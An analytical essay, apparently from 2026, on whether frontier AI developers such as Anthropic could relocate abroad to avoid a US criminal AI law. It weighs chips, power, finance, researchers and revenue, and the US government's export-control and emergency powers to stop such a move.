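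Renting makes a move easier in one way, because a tenant has no buildings to sell. The five developers together used only about 30% of the world's AI chips, so a rich developer could try to outbid other customers for the rest. But outside the United States and China, it would have to outbid a large share of those customers at once.

### How quickly another country could catch up

The distribution of chips could change fast. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the total stock grows at that rate, about 60% of it is less than a year old. If that growth continued for two years and the United States received only half of the new chips, its share of the total would fall from 72% to about 54%, even if no existing chip moved.

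A developer couldn't easily bring about such a shift alone. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, says chip production now limits how fast anyone can add computing power and takes years to expand. A developer that abandoned its American data centres would have to queue for new chips behind rivals that had kept theirs. China could not make up the shortage. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

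Electricity is another obstacle to moving abroad. OpenAI's computers could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Pilz and colleagues calculated that if trends continued, the leading AI site in 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They think companies may spread training across several sites to find enough power. This would help a developer abroad, which could then combine smaller data centres in different countries.

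Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that American projects move faster than those in most other countries, although limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are slowing them. Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract developers, but building there exposes a developer to the risk of war. In April 2026, during the war in Iran, Epoch AI warned that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Europe does not have this problem, but in May 2025 Epoch AI described the roles of France and Germany in large AI systems as marginal.

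A company could therefore reduce its dependence on American chips over five or ten years if it directed its new capacity elsewhere, but it would have to start well before a prosecutor took an interest in it. A criminal law that Congress debated for several years might give it enough warning.

### Money already raised and money still needed

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The Next Web (2026) gives the Chinese figure as $12.4 billion and says that California alone received $218 billion. Some of the money invested in America came from abroad. According to Stanford HAI, SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi joined OpenAI and Oracle in Stargate, a venture that plans to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in American data centres by 2029. Such investors might follow a developer to another country if they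 thought it could still compete.

American stock markets would be harder to replace. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November IPO, more than any company before it. SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June. Saudi Aramco's 2019 offering in Riyadh raised $25.6 billion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club*. OpenAI may go public as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

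Anthropic could pay for a move out of its savings. At the end of June it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly all the money it had ever raised, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that by the end of September it had committed to spending about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing. It depends on revenue and investors to pay for what its savings can't cover, so losing access to American finance would hurt it most in later years.

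How far these commitments tie Anthropic to the United States depends on their terms. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that Anthropic can cancel a contract with SpaceX from 2027 with 90 days' notice, while a $110 billion contract with Amazon lasts until 2036. Anthropic must also pay Google $111 billion and Microsoft $31 billion. It owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft this money, $252 billion in total, whether or not it uses the computers. It has also agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two smaller companies, Nscale and Lambda. Nscale is British, so a developer can rent chips from a company outside the United States, though that company may still keep them in an American building.

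### Researchers are harder to count

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. Moving them abroad would be a much smaller job than replacing a million chips, but each employee can refuse to move.

More AI researchers and developers live in the United States than in any other country, but far fewer are moving there than before. Stanford HAI found that arrivals had fallen by 89% since 2017 and by 80% in the last year. That means that for every 100 people who came in 2017, about 55 came in the year before last and 11 in the last year. A frontier developer that left would find more researchers abroad than it would have a few years ago, though most of the experienced ones would still be in the United States.

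No criminal law on AI caused this decline. If Congress passed one now, arrivals might keep falling for the same reasons, and opponents would be tempted to blame the law.

Immigration rules can tie researchers to a country or push them out. An American who followed her employer to London would need a British visa, and a foreigner in San Francisco might lose her right to stay if her employer left. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that immigration limits could make it harder to recruit and keep staff. It also lists "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" among the ways a government might act against the company, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). A government that took such actions could drive researchers abroad more quickly than a criminal law would. Foreign researchers would be the most exposed,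 and in the tax studies foreign inventors were also the most ready to move.

Anthropic's stock market listing made thousands of its employees millionaires. Employees who have not yet earned all their shares have a reason to stay with the company, wherever it is based. Once they can sell their shares, they can afford to resign, take a lower salary abroad or stop working. The listing gave Anthropic another tie to the United States, but it may also have made employees more likely to leave the company.

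### Users abroad, revenue at home

A count of users would badly overstate how much money a developer could earn without the American market. In September 2025 nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). Yet Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that American customers provided nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's revenue that year. Both can be true because subscriptions brought in only $789 million of the company's $4.6 billion in revenue. Most of the rest came from customers who paid according to how much they used Claude, many of them businesses.

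Anthropic also depends on other companies to reach its customers. In 2025 it made 47% of its sales through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and the two companies kept about 16 cents of every dollar. They are also its suppliers and investors, so if they stopped dealing with Anthropic after it moved, it could lose computers, funding and much of its income at once. In the first nine months of 2026, five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue. Anthropic did not name them, and some may not be American.

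A developer abroad could legally keep selling to Americans unless the government stopped it, but it is uncertain how many would keep buying. A bank or a federal contractor might care a great deal where its supplier had its headquarters, even if a software company did not.

### How much developers already do abroad

Frontier developers already do some of their work in several countries. In September 2025 Anthropic said it would triple its overseas staff and fill more than 100 posts in Dublin, London and Zurich. Zonebourse's *Anthropic triple ses effectifs internationaux pour soutenir la demande mondiale* reported that Zurich would get a research centre. These offices give staff somewhere to transfer to, and the company already has a payroll there and knows the local employment law. But the roughly 200 people Anthropic had in Britain early in 2026 would be about 4% of its September workforce,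 so the company is still centred in San Francisco.

Researchers and chips can also be in different countries. Current American rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent AI chips outside China, according to Epoch AI. A developer could likewise move its researchers to a country such as France to avoid one law and rent chips in a third country to avoid another.

Small groups of researchers have left large laboratories and built serious rivals. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which was worth about $1.5 trillion at its listing price five years later. Mistral's founders also left large laboratories, and started their company in Paris. But Anthropic stayed in San Francisco, where it could use American investors and cloud companies, and Epoch AI does not list Mistral among the five developers at the frontier of computing power. These histories fit the view that talented people can start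 an AI company almost anywhere but need American chips and money to reach the frontier, though two companies can't establish a rule and their founders may have had very different aims.

### The exit condition with numbers

These figures make it possible to work the exit condition for a frontier developer, a start-up and a researcher. The version that allows for obeying the law, with the weight w for dread of prison, is:

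w × (q_safe − q_leave) × L > C − K

The developer is an American company worth $1.5 trillion, like Anthropic at its listing price. Moving its work to foreign data centres would cost it about $250 billion in cloud contracts it could no longer use and $200 billion in lost customers, staff and time. The start-up has ten people and is worth $20 million. It rents its chips, so moving would cost it only $1 million, but it would also lose American customers worth $5 million. The researcher earns $1 million a year and has an offer of $700,000 abroad. Over five years she would lose $1.5 million in pay, and she values the upheaval to her family at $200,000.

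Suppose that the offence is causing harm and, unlike Slabe's, also covers individuals. Apart from the costs of leaving, the figures in the table are invented:

| | Frontier developer | Start-up | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of leaving, C | $450 billion | $6 million | $1.7 million |
| Cost of obeying the law, K | $1 billion | $2 million | None |
| Loss from a conviction, L | $100 billion | $20 million | $20 million |
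| Chance of conviction if it or she obeys, q_safe | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Chance of conviction after leaving, q_leave | 1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Weight on the risk, w | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Value of the lower risk | $1 billion | $0.2 million | $0.8 million |
| Cost of leaving minus cost of obeying | $449 billion | $4 million | $1.7 million |

All three would stay, but some of these results are much more secure than others.

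No plausible fine would make a frontier developer leave the United States. Even if a conviction destroyed the whole company, leaving would pay only if it cut the chance of conviction by 30 percentage points, and only a very badly written law would convict careful companies that often. The cost of leaving, C, matters more. If the developer moved only its executives and kept its American computers and customers, C might be under $2 billion, and the move could pay on these figures. But most of its business would still be within reach of American courts, so its chance of conviction would probably fall by less than one percentage point.

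Under a ban, whether the company should leave depends on how much of its value comes from the forbidden work. If it had a 20% chance of conviction after leaving, and a conviction would take everything it had left, leaving would cost it $450 billion at once and, on average, another $210 billion from the risk of conviction. It should therefore leave if obeying the ban would cost it more than $660 billion, or 44% of its value. If leaving cost $1.2 trillion at once, which is closer to Redwood Research's view of the obstacles, that threshold would rise to 84%.

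Thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that its main business plan is to have AI improve itself, and that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. If that reading is right, a ban on such work would take away some of Anthropic's future profits. But it would also stop the company's American rivals, so Anthropic would keep much of its present market unless foreign developers continued the work.

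The people in charge might decide differently. Anthropic's seven founders own about 10% of the company, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the listing price. They would bear about $45 billion of the $450 billion cost of leaving, or $6.4 billion each on average. Each would still have about $15 billion, and many people that rich would give up $6.4 billion to avoid a serious risk of prison. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, but an independent trust can choose a majority of the directors and might oppose a ruinous move. A founder who feared prison could also resign and keep their shares.

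The start-up's result is easier to reverse. If its American customers were worth less than $1.2 million to it, it would save money by moving abroad and giving them up, because it would avoid $2 million in testing and record-keeping. The reduced risk of punishment is worth only $200,000, so it would be leaving mainly because of compliance costs, as small companies probably did after Sarbanes-Oxley. If the law exempted start-ups from testing and record-keeping, this one would stay even without American customers. Moving but continuing to sell to Americans would save it little, since it would still have to comply.

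If a ban covered its only product, the start-up would lose its whole $20 million value by staying. It would be better off moving unless nearly all of that value came from American customers or no foreign cloud company would rent it chips. A team of ten cannot currently build a frontier system by itself, so this case matters mainly if the law defines the banned systems broadly.

Under the offence of harm, the researcher's decision depends mostly on the foreign salary. She would leave if the new employer offered more than $880,000 a year. She would also accept the original offer if she dreaded prison enough to give the risk a weight above about 21. That is high, but nobody knows what weight real researchers would give it.

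A ban could persuade her to leave even if she did not fear prison. If the best lawful job at home paid $600,000 a year, obeying the ban would cost her $2 million over five years, while moving would cost her $1.7 million. She would stay if the lawful job paid more than $660,000 a year, or if the ban also applied to citizens abroad and she thought moving carried more than a 0.15% chance of conviction over the five years. Extending the ban abroad could therefore influence a cautious researcher even if extradition was unlikely.

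### Countries with less to hold a developer

A British or French liability law would apply to companies that could leave with much less disruption. Google DeepMind is based in London and would probably lose more by leaving the city than any other frontier developer, because so many of its researchers have settled there. But its parent is American and owns its chips, so Google could transfer the managers who risked prosecution to California without losing computing capacity or customers. The researchers would be slower to follow, and some would probably join other British companies.

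Mistral is a French developer whose founders might be reluctant to leave France for personal and political reasons. Being European may also help it sell to European governments. But if staying became harder, Mistral would come under pressure to leave sooner than a company with $250 billion in contracts in its home country.

Britain and France would therefore have to rely more on developers wanting access to their customers. Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026 was about $35 billion. If Britain provided 5% of that and Anthropic kept 10% of its revenue as profit, its British profit would be about $175 million a year. At the same margin, the United States, with two-thirds of revenue, would provide about $2.3 billion. A law that created a 1% annual chance of losing $20 billion would add $200 million a year in expected penalties. Anthropic would do better to stop selling in Britain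 than accept that risk, but it would accept it to keep selling in the United States.

The 5% share is a guess. At 6%, Anthropic's British profit would be $210 million and the company would stay. Even at 5%, it might stay if precautions reduced the risk or if it hoped the small British market would grow. A British legislator could ask developers for their revenue by country before setting the penalties.

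France could increase its influence by persuading the European Union to adopt the offence, because a developer would then have to give up a much larger market to avoid it. Britain, which is outside the EU, could instead make the offence similar to American law, so that a company already taking precautions in the United States would have little more to do.

Small countries would still gain something from a law that developers could avoid. If a developer withdrew from Britain, fewer people there would use its systems, which would reduce some of the risk. Parliament might consider that a success, but British businesses would lose the systems' benefits, and AI agents operating abroad could still attack British computers.

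### Cheaper training and open-weight models

China's progress suggests a developer may not need most of the world's chips to come close to the frontier. In March 2026 the best American model led its closest Chinese rival by only 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), although China had about a tenth of the computing power. DeepSeek's R1 had briefly matched the leading American model a year earlier. If Chinese companies can do this, perhaps an American developer could too from Paris or Abu Dhabi.

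The comparison has weaknesses. American developers have since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the gap may be wider now than it was in March. The private investment figures also leave out Chinese state support, which an American company in Paris could not count on. Good scores also don't guarantee income, since Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. A developer that left might build a nearly equal model and still lose most of its business, because it would have fewer chips to serve customers with. OpenAI used about half of its computing power to serve customers in 2025.

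Efficiency gains matter more under a ban that sets a fixed limit on capability. Suppose the computing power needed to build a given system falls by two-thirds every year. A foreign laboratory with a tenth of the necessary chips could build the system in about two years without buying any more. If its chip supply also grew 2.5-fold a year, it would need only about 14 months. A developer competing for customers would still need as many chips as its rivals, since they would become more efficient too. But a group that only wanted to build the banned system could wait until it needed few enough chips to rent them abroad.

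Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make moving abroad easier. Researchers who left an American laboratory could start with a published Chinese model and avoid much of the cost of training. They would lose whatever lead their old laboratory had over that model, but a lead of only a few months would do little to keep them at home.

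## Whether a government could stop a frontier developer from leaving

Even if a developer could afford to leave, its government might not let it. The United States has four main powers it could use to stop a company from leaving. Redwood Research's argument that frontier companies can't leave relies mostly on export controls and emergency economic powers.

| Power | What it covers | Who can use it |
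|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Chips, model weights and other technology | The Commerce Department, at the president's direction |
| The deemed export rule | Technology that a company shares with foreign staff in the United States | The Commerce Department |
| Emergency economic powers | Money, property and contracts in which a foreigner has an interest | The president, after declaring an emergency |
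| Taxes on departure | Companies' and individuals' gains | Congress, which has to pass them |

### Chips and model weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A company that ships controlled chips to its own data centre abroad is exporting them, even though it still owns them, so BIS has a strong legal basis for stopping the shipment.

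In November 2026 BIS made a company's access to advanced chips depend more on where it has its headquarters. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. An American developer can therefore expand in Singapore without a licence for its chips, but it would lose the exemption if it moved its headquarters there. The rule does not add Britain or France to the list, though BIS said it might add other countries.

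The same rule covers rented computing power. Chinese companies could generally rent American chips in third countries, but suppliers now need a licence if a data centre gives such companies more than a set amount of computing power. A future rule might treat an American developer that had moved abroad the same way. The legal basis is doubtful, because BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its regulations. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority, but Congress has not passed it.

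Model weights are easier to move than chips, and the US government currently controls them less tightly. The Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced models on the export control list in January 2025. The Trump administration said it would not enforce that rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the control, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An American developer can now apparently send its weights to a London office without a licence, unless some other restriction applies.

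BIS can close this gap by sending the company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it needs a licence from then on. But a company planning to leave could copy its weights abroad before the letter arrived. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. That is a good objection to controls on weights alone, but a developer also needs enough chips to run its models, and the government can stop those at a port.

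### Foreign staff, money and taxes

The deemed export rule treats a company that gives controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. Showing controlled source code to a German engineer in San Francisco, for example, counts as exporting it to Germany. The rule does not cover permanent residents. It can stop a developer from sharing technology with its foreign staff but can't prevent those staff from leaving.

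The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the president his power over money. Once he declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, he can block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, such as a lease on a French data centre or the transfer of patents to an Irish parent. A developer could argue that its decision to leave was not a foreign threat. Redwood Research expects that courts would accept the loss of American control over frontier AI as a sufficient reason.

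The Act also forbids controls on "informational materials". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says an AI model and its outputs arguably fall within this exception. It would be harder to argue that chips or bank transfers do.

Taxes have the firmest legal basis of the four powers, but they only make leaving more expensive. As with inversions, a company may owe tax on models it transfers abroad. Americans who emigrate owe no exit tax, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. If they give up their citizenship and are worth $2 million or more, the tax code generally treats them as having sold all their assets. An Anthropic founder with $21 billion of shares, nearly all of it gain, would owe about $4 billion at a rate of 20%. The founder could avoid the bill by remaining American, but would then still be subject to a ban that covered citizens abroad.

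### Exchanging one crime for another

Wilfully breaching export controls or an emergency order is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years, the same as under the Sanders-Casar bill.

Suppose moving the company abroad would cut an executive's chance of conviction under a ban from 50% to 20%, but the move carried a 40% chance of conviction for illegal exports. If the two risks were independent, his chance of at least one conviction would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.6, or 52%, slightly more than if he had stayed. Extradition from Britain, for example, might also be easier for the export offence, because Britain punishes unlicensed exports of sensitive technology but has no ban on superintelligence.

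This risk arises only if an export control applies when the company moves. An executive who transferred the weights before BIS sent a letter might have committed no export offence.

### The June 2026 directive

The Commerce Department first used export controls to restrict access to an AI model on 12 June 2026. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations. Amazon researchers then reported a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to pause the release and sent the export control order when that request failed, according to an official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

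The order was an "is informed" letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

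Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm and complied that night. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that a control on the weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

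The government withdrew the controls in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5. He also dropped the licence requirement for their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The remaining controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to some future models. But it maintained that much weaker models could do everything the Amazon researchers had demonstrated. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep foreigners from using the models. The department may have chosen export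 law mainly because it was the quickest way to stop a release.

The order's legal basis was weak in several places. Harvard Law Review notes that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from a limited set of countries, but his order covered foreigners from every country. It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything to its users, because someone who uses a model over the internet never receives its weights or source code. Four members of Congress asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice procedure that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technology. A customer sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

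These doubts would help a departing developer less, because it would be sending the weights themselves abroad. Rozenshtein considers weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls. But a move to London would have little to do with Chinese or Russian military intelligence, so the department would probably have to rely on its power over emerging technology, and a court might require it to follow the full procedure.

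### How China treated Manus

China used its control over people as well as over business deals. Butterfly Effect, the company behind the AI agent Manus, started in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In 2025 it moved its headquarters and key staff to Singapore and laid off other employees in China. Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion. It was unclear at the time whether Beijing would claim authority over a deal outside its borders, according to The Straits Times' *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data*.

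Chinese regulators began reviewing Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus within weeks. In March 2026 the authorities barred two of Manus's three founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited foreign investment in Manus and told the parties to withdraw from the deal, according to Crellin's (2026) *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

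When China ordered the reversal of Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, the deal had already closed and investors, including the Chinese company Tencent, had been paid. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its internal data, and Manus's founders were considering raising about $1 billion to help buy the company back. On 11 August Manus said it was becoming independent again, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). It is unclear whether the two founders can now leave China.

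Beijing did not stop Manus from moving to Singapore and does not appear to have ordered it back, but it did block the company's sale to Meta. Moving the headquarters gave little protection because Manus had developed its product in China and two of its founders were within reach of the Chinese police. Duncan Clark, who runs a consultancy on China, told CNBC that founders would now know "if you start in China, you stay in China", according to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*. Founders could also conclude that they should leave China before building anything and not return.

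An American president can block a foreign takeover of an American company on national security grounds. That might prevent a developer from leaving through a merger, as companies did in tax inversions. But the United States has no ready equivalent of the Chinese travel ban for a founder who has not been charged with a crime.

### What the government could not or might not stop

American citizens can generally emigrate, and officials can't normally detain an engineer just because her skills are valuable. A judge can order a defendant to stay in the country, as one did with Binance's founder. Officials could forbid the engineer to share controlled technical information with foreign colleagues, but a violation would be hard to prove because much of what she knew would be general skill or published research.

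A developer could also move gradually. Redwood Research predicts a substantial backlash even against that, but the evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic announced a large expansion abroad in 2025, and the government's later actions against it concerned other disputes. The Biden-era rule that would have made companies keep at least half their computing power in the United States is gone. The November 2026 rule even makes it easier for American companies than for others to install chips in the five countries. If the government reacted only when the headquarters moved, the developer might have far less to lose by then.

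Finally, all these powers except the taxes depend on the administration's willingness to use them, and a president might choose not to. If Congress passed a liability law over his objections, he might sympathise with a developer that wanted to leave. But a president who valued American leadership in AI would probably prefer to keep the company by promising not to prosecute it, which would give it little reason to go. The greater risk is that a developer expects a stricter president to follow and leaves while the friendly one is still in office.

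### The rule of law and foreign talent

Export controls are meant to keep technology away from dangerous foreign users. A president who used them to keep a company within reach of American prosecutors would be going beyond that purpose, but the June directive shows that he might not have to explain much. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the order's breadth unprecedented and said it was unclear why the department had singled out Anthropic. According to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare" against the company or reflected extreme concern for national security.

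Thomas Knapp's best argument for leaving is that a power to stop companies from fleeing a just law would also work against a company fleeing political persecution. His legal argument in The Garrison Center is weaker. He reasons that the government can't control AI models because they are code, which courts have treated as speech. Even if models are speech, the government may restrict some speech for a strong enough reason. The appeals court that issued the encryption ruling he relies on also withdrew it.

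Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set standards and a defined process if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off. Congress could do the same for departures by requiring a licence to move frontier weights abroad, publishing the grounds for refusal, setting a deadline for decisions and letting companies appeal to a court. That would be much easier to reconcile with the rule of law than a secret letter, but companies would have notice of the law and could move their weights before it took effect.

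Even a fair law could make foreign researchers reluctant to come. Rozenshtein warns that controls on weights would make it very difficult for frontier companies to recruit abroad, because foreign staff could lose access to the models they had come to work on. Kahn reports that Gary Marcus predicted the June directive would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China. The government restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees within two weeks, which may have limited the damage, but a permanent control would give researchers a stronger reason to leave.

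Founders might also avoid a country they could not later leave. Suppose a founder thinks there is a 10% chance that she will need to move her company, and that being unable to move it would cost her half its value. The barrier then makes starting in the United States worth 5% less to her. Access to American chips and investors is probably worth more than that to someone who hopes to build a frontier developer, but perhaps not to the founder of a small start-up.
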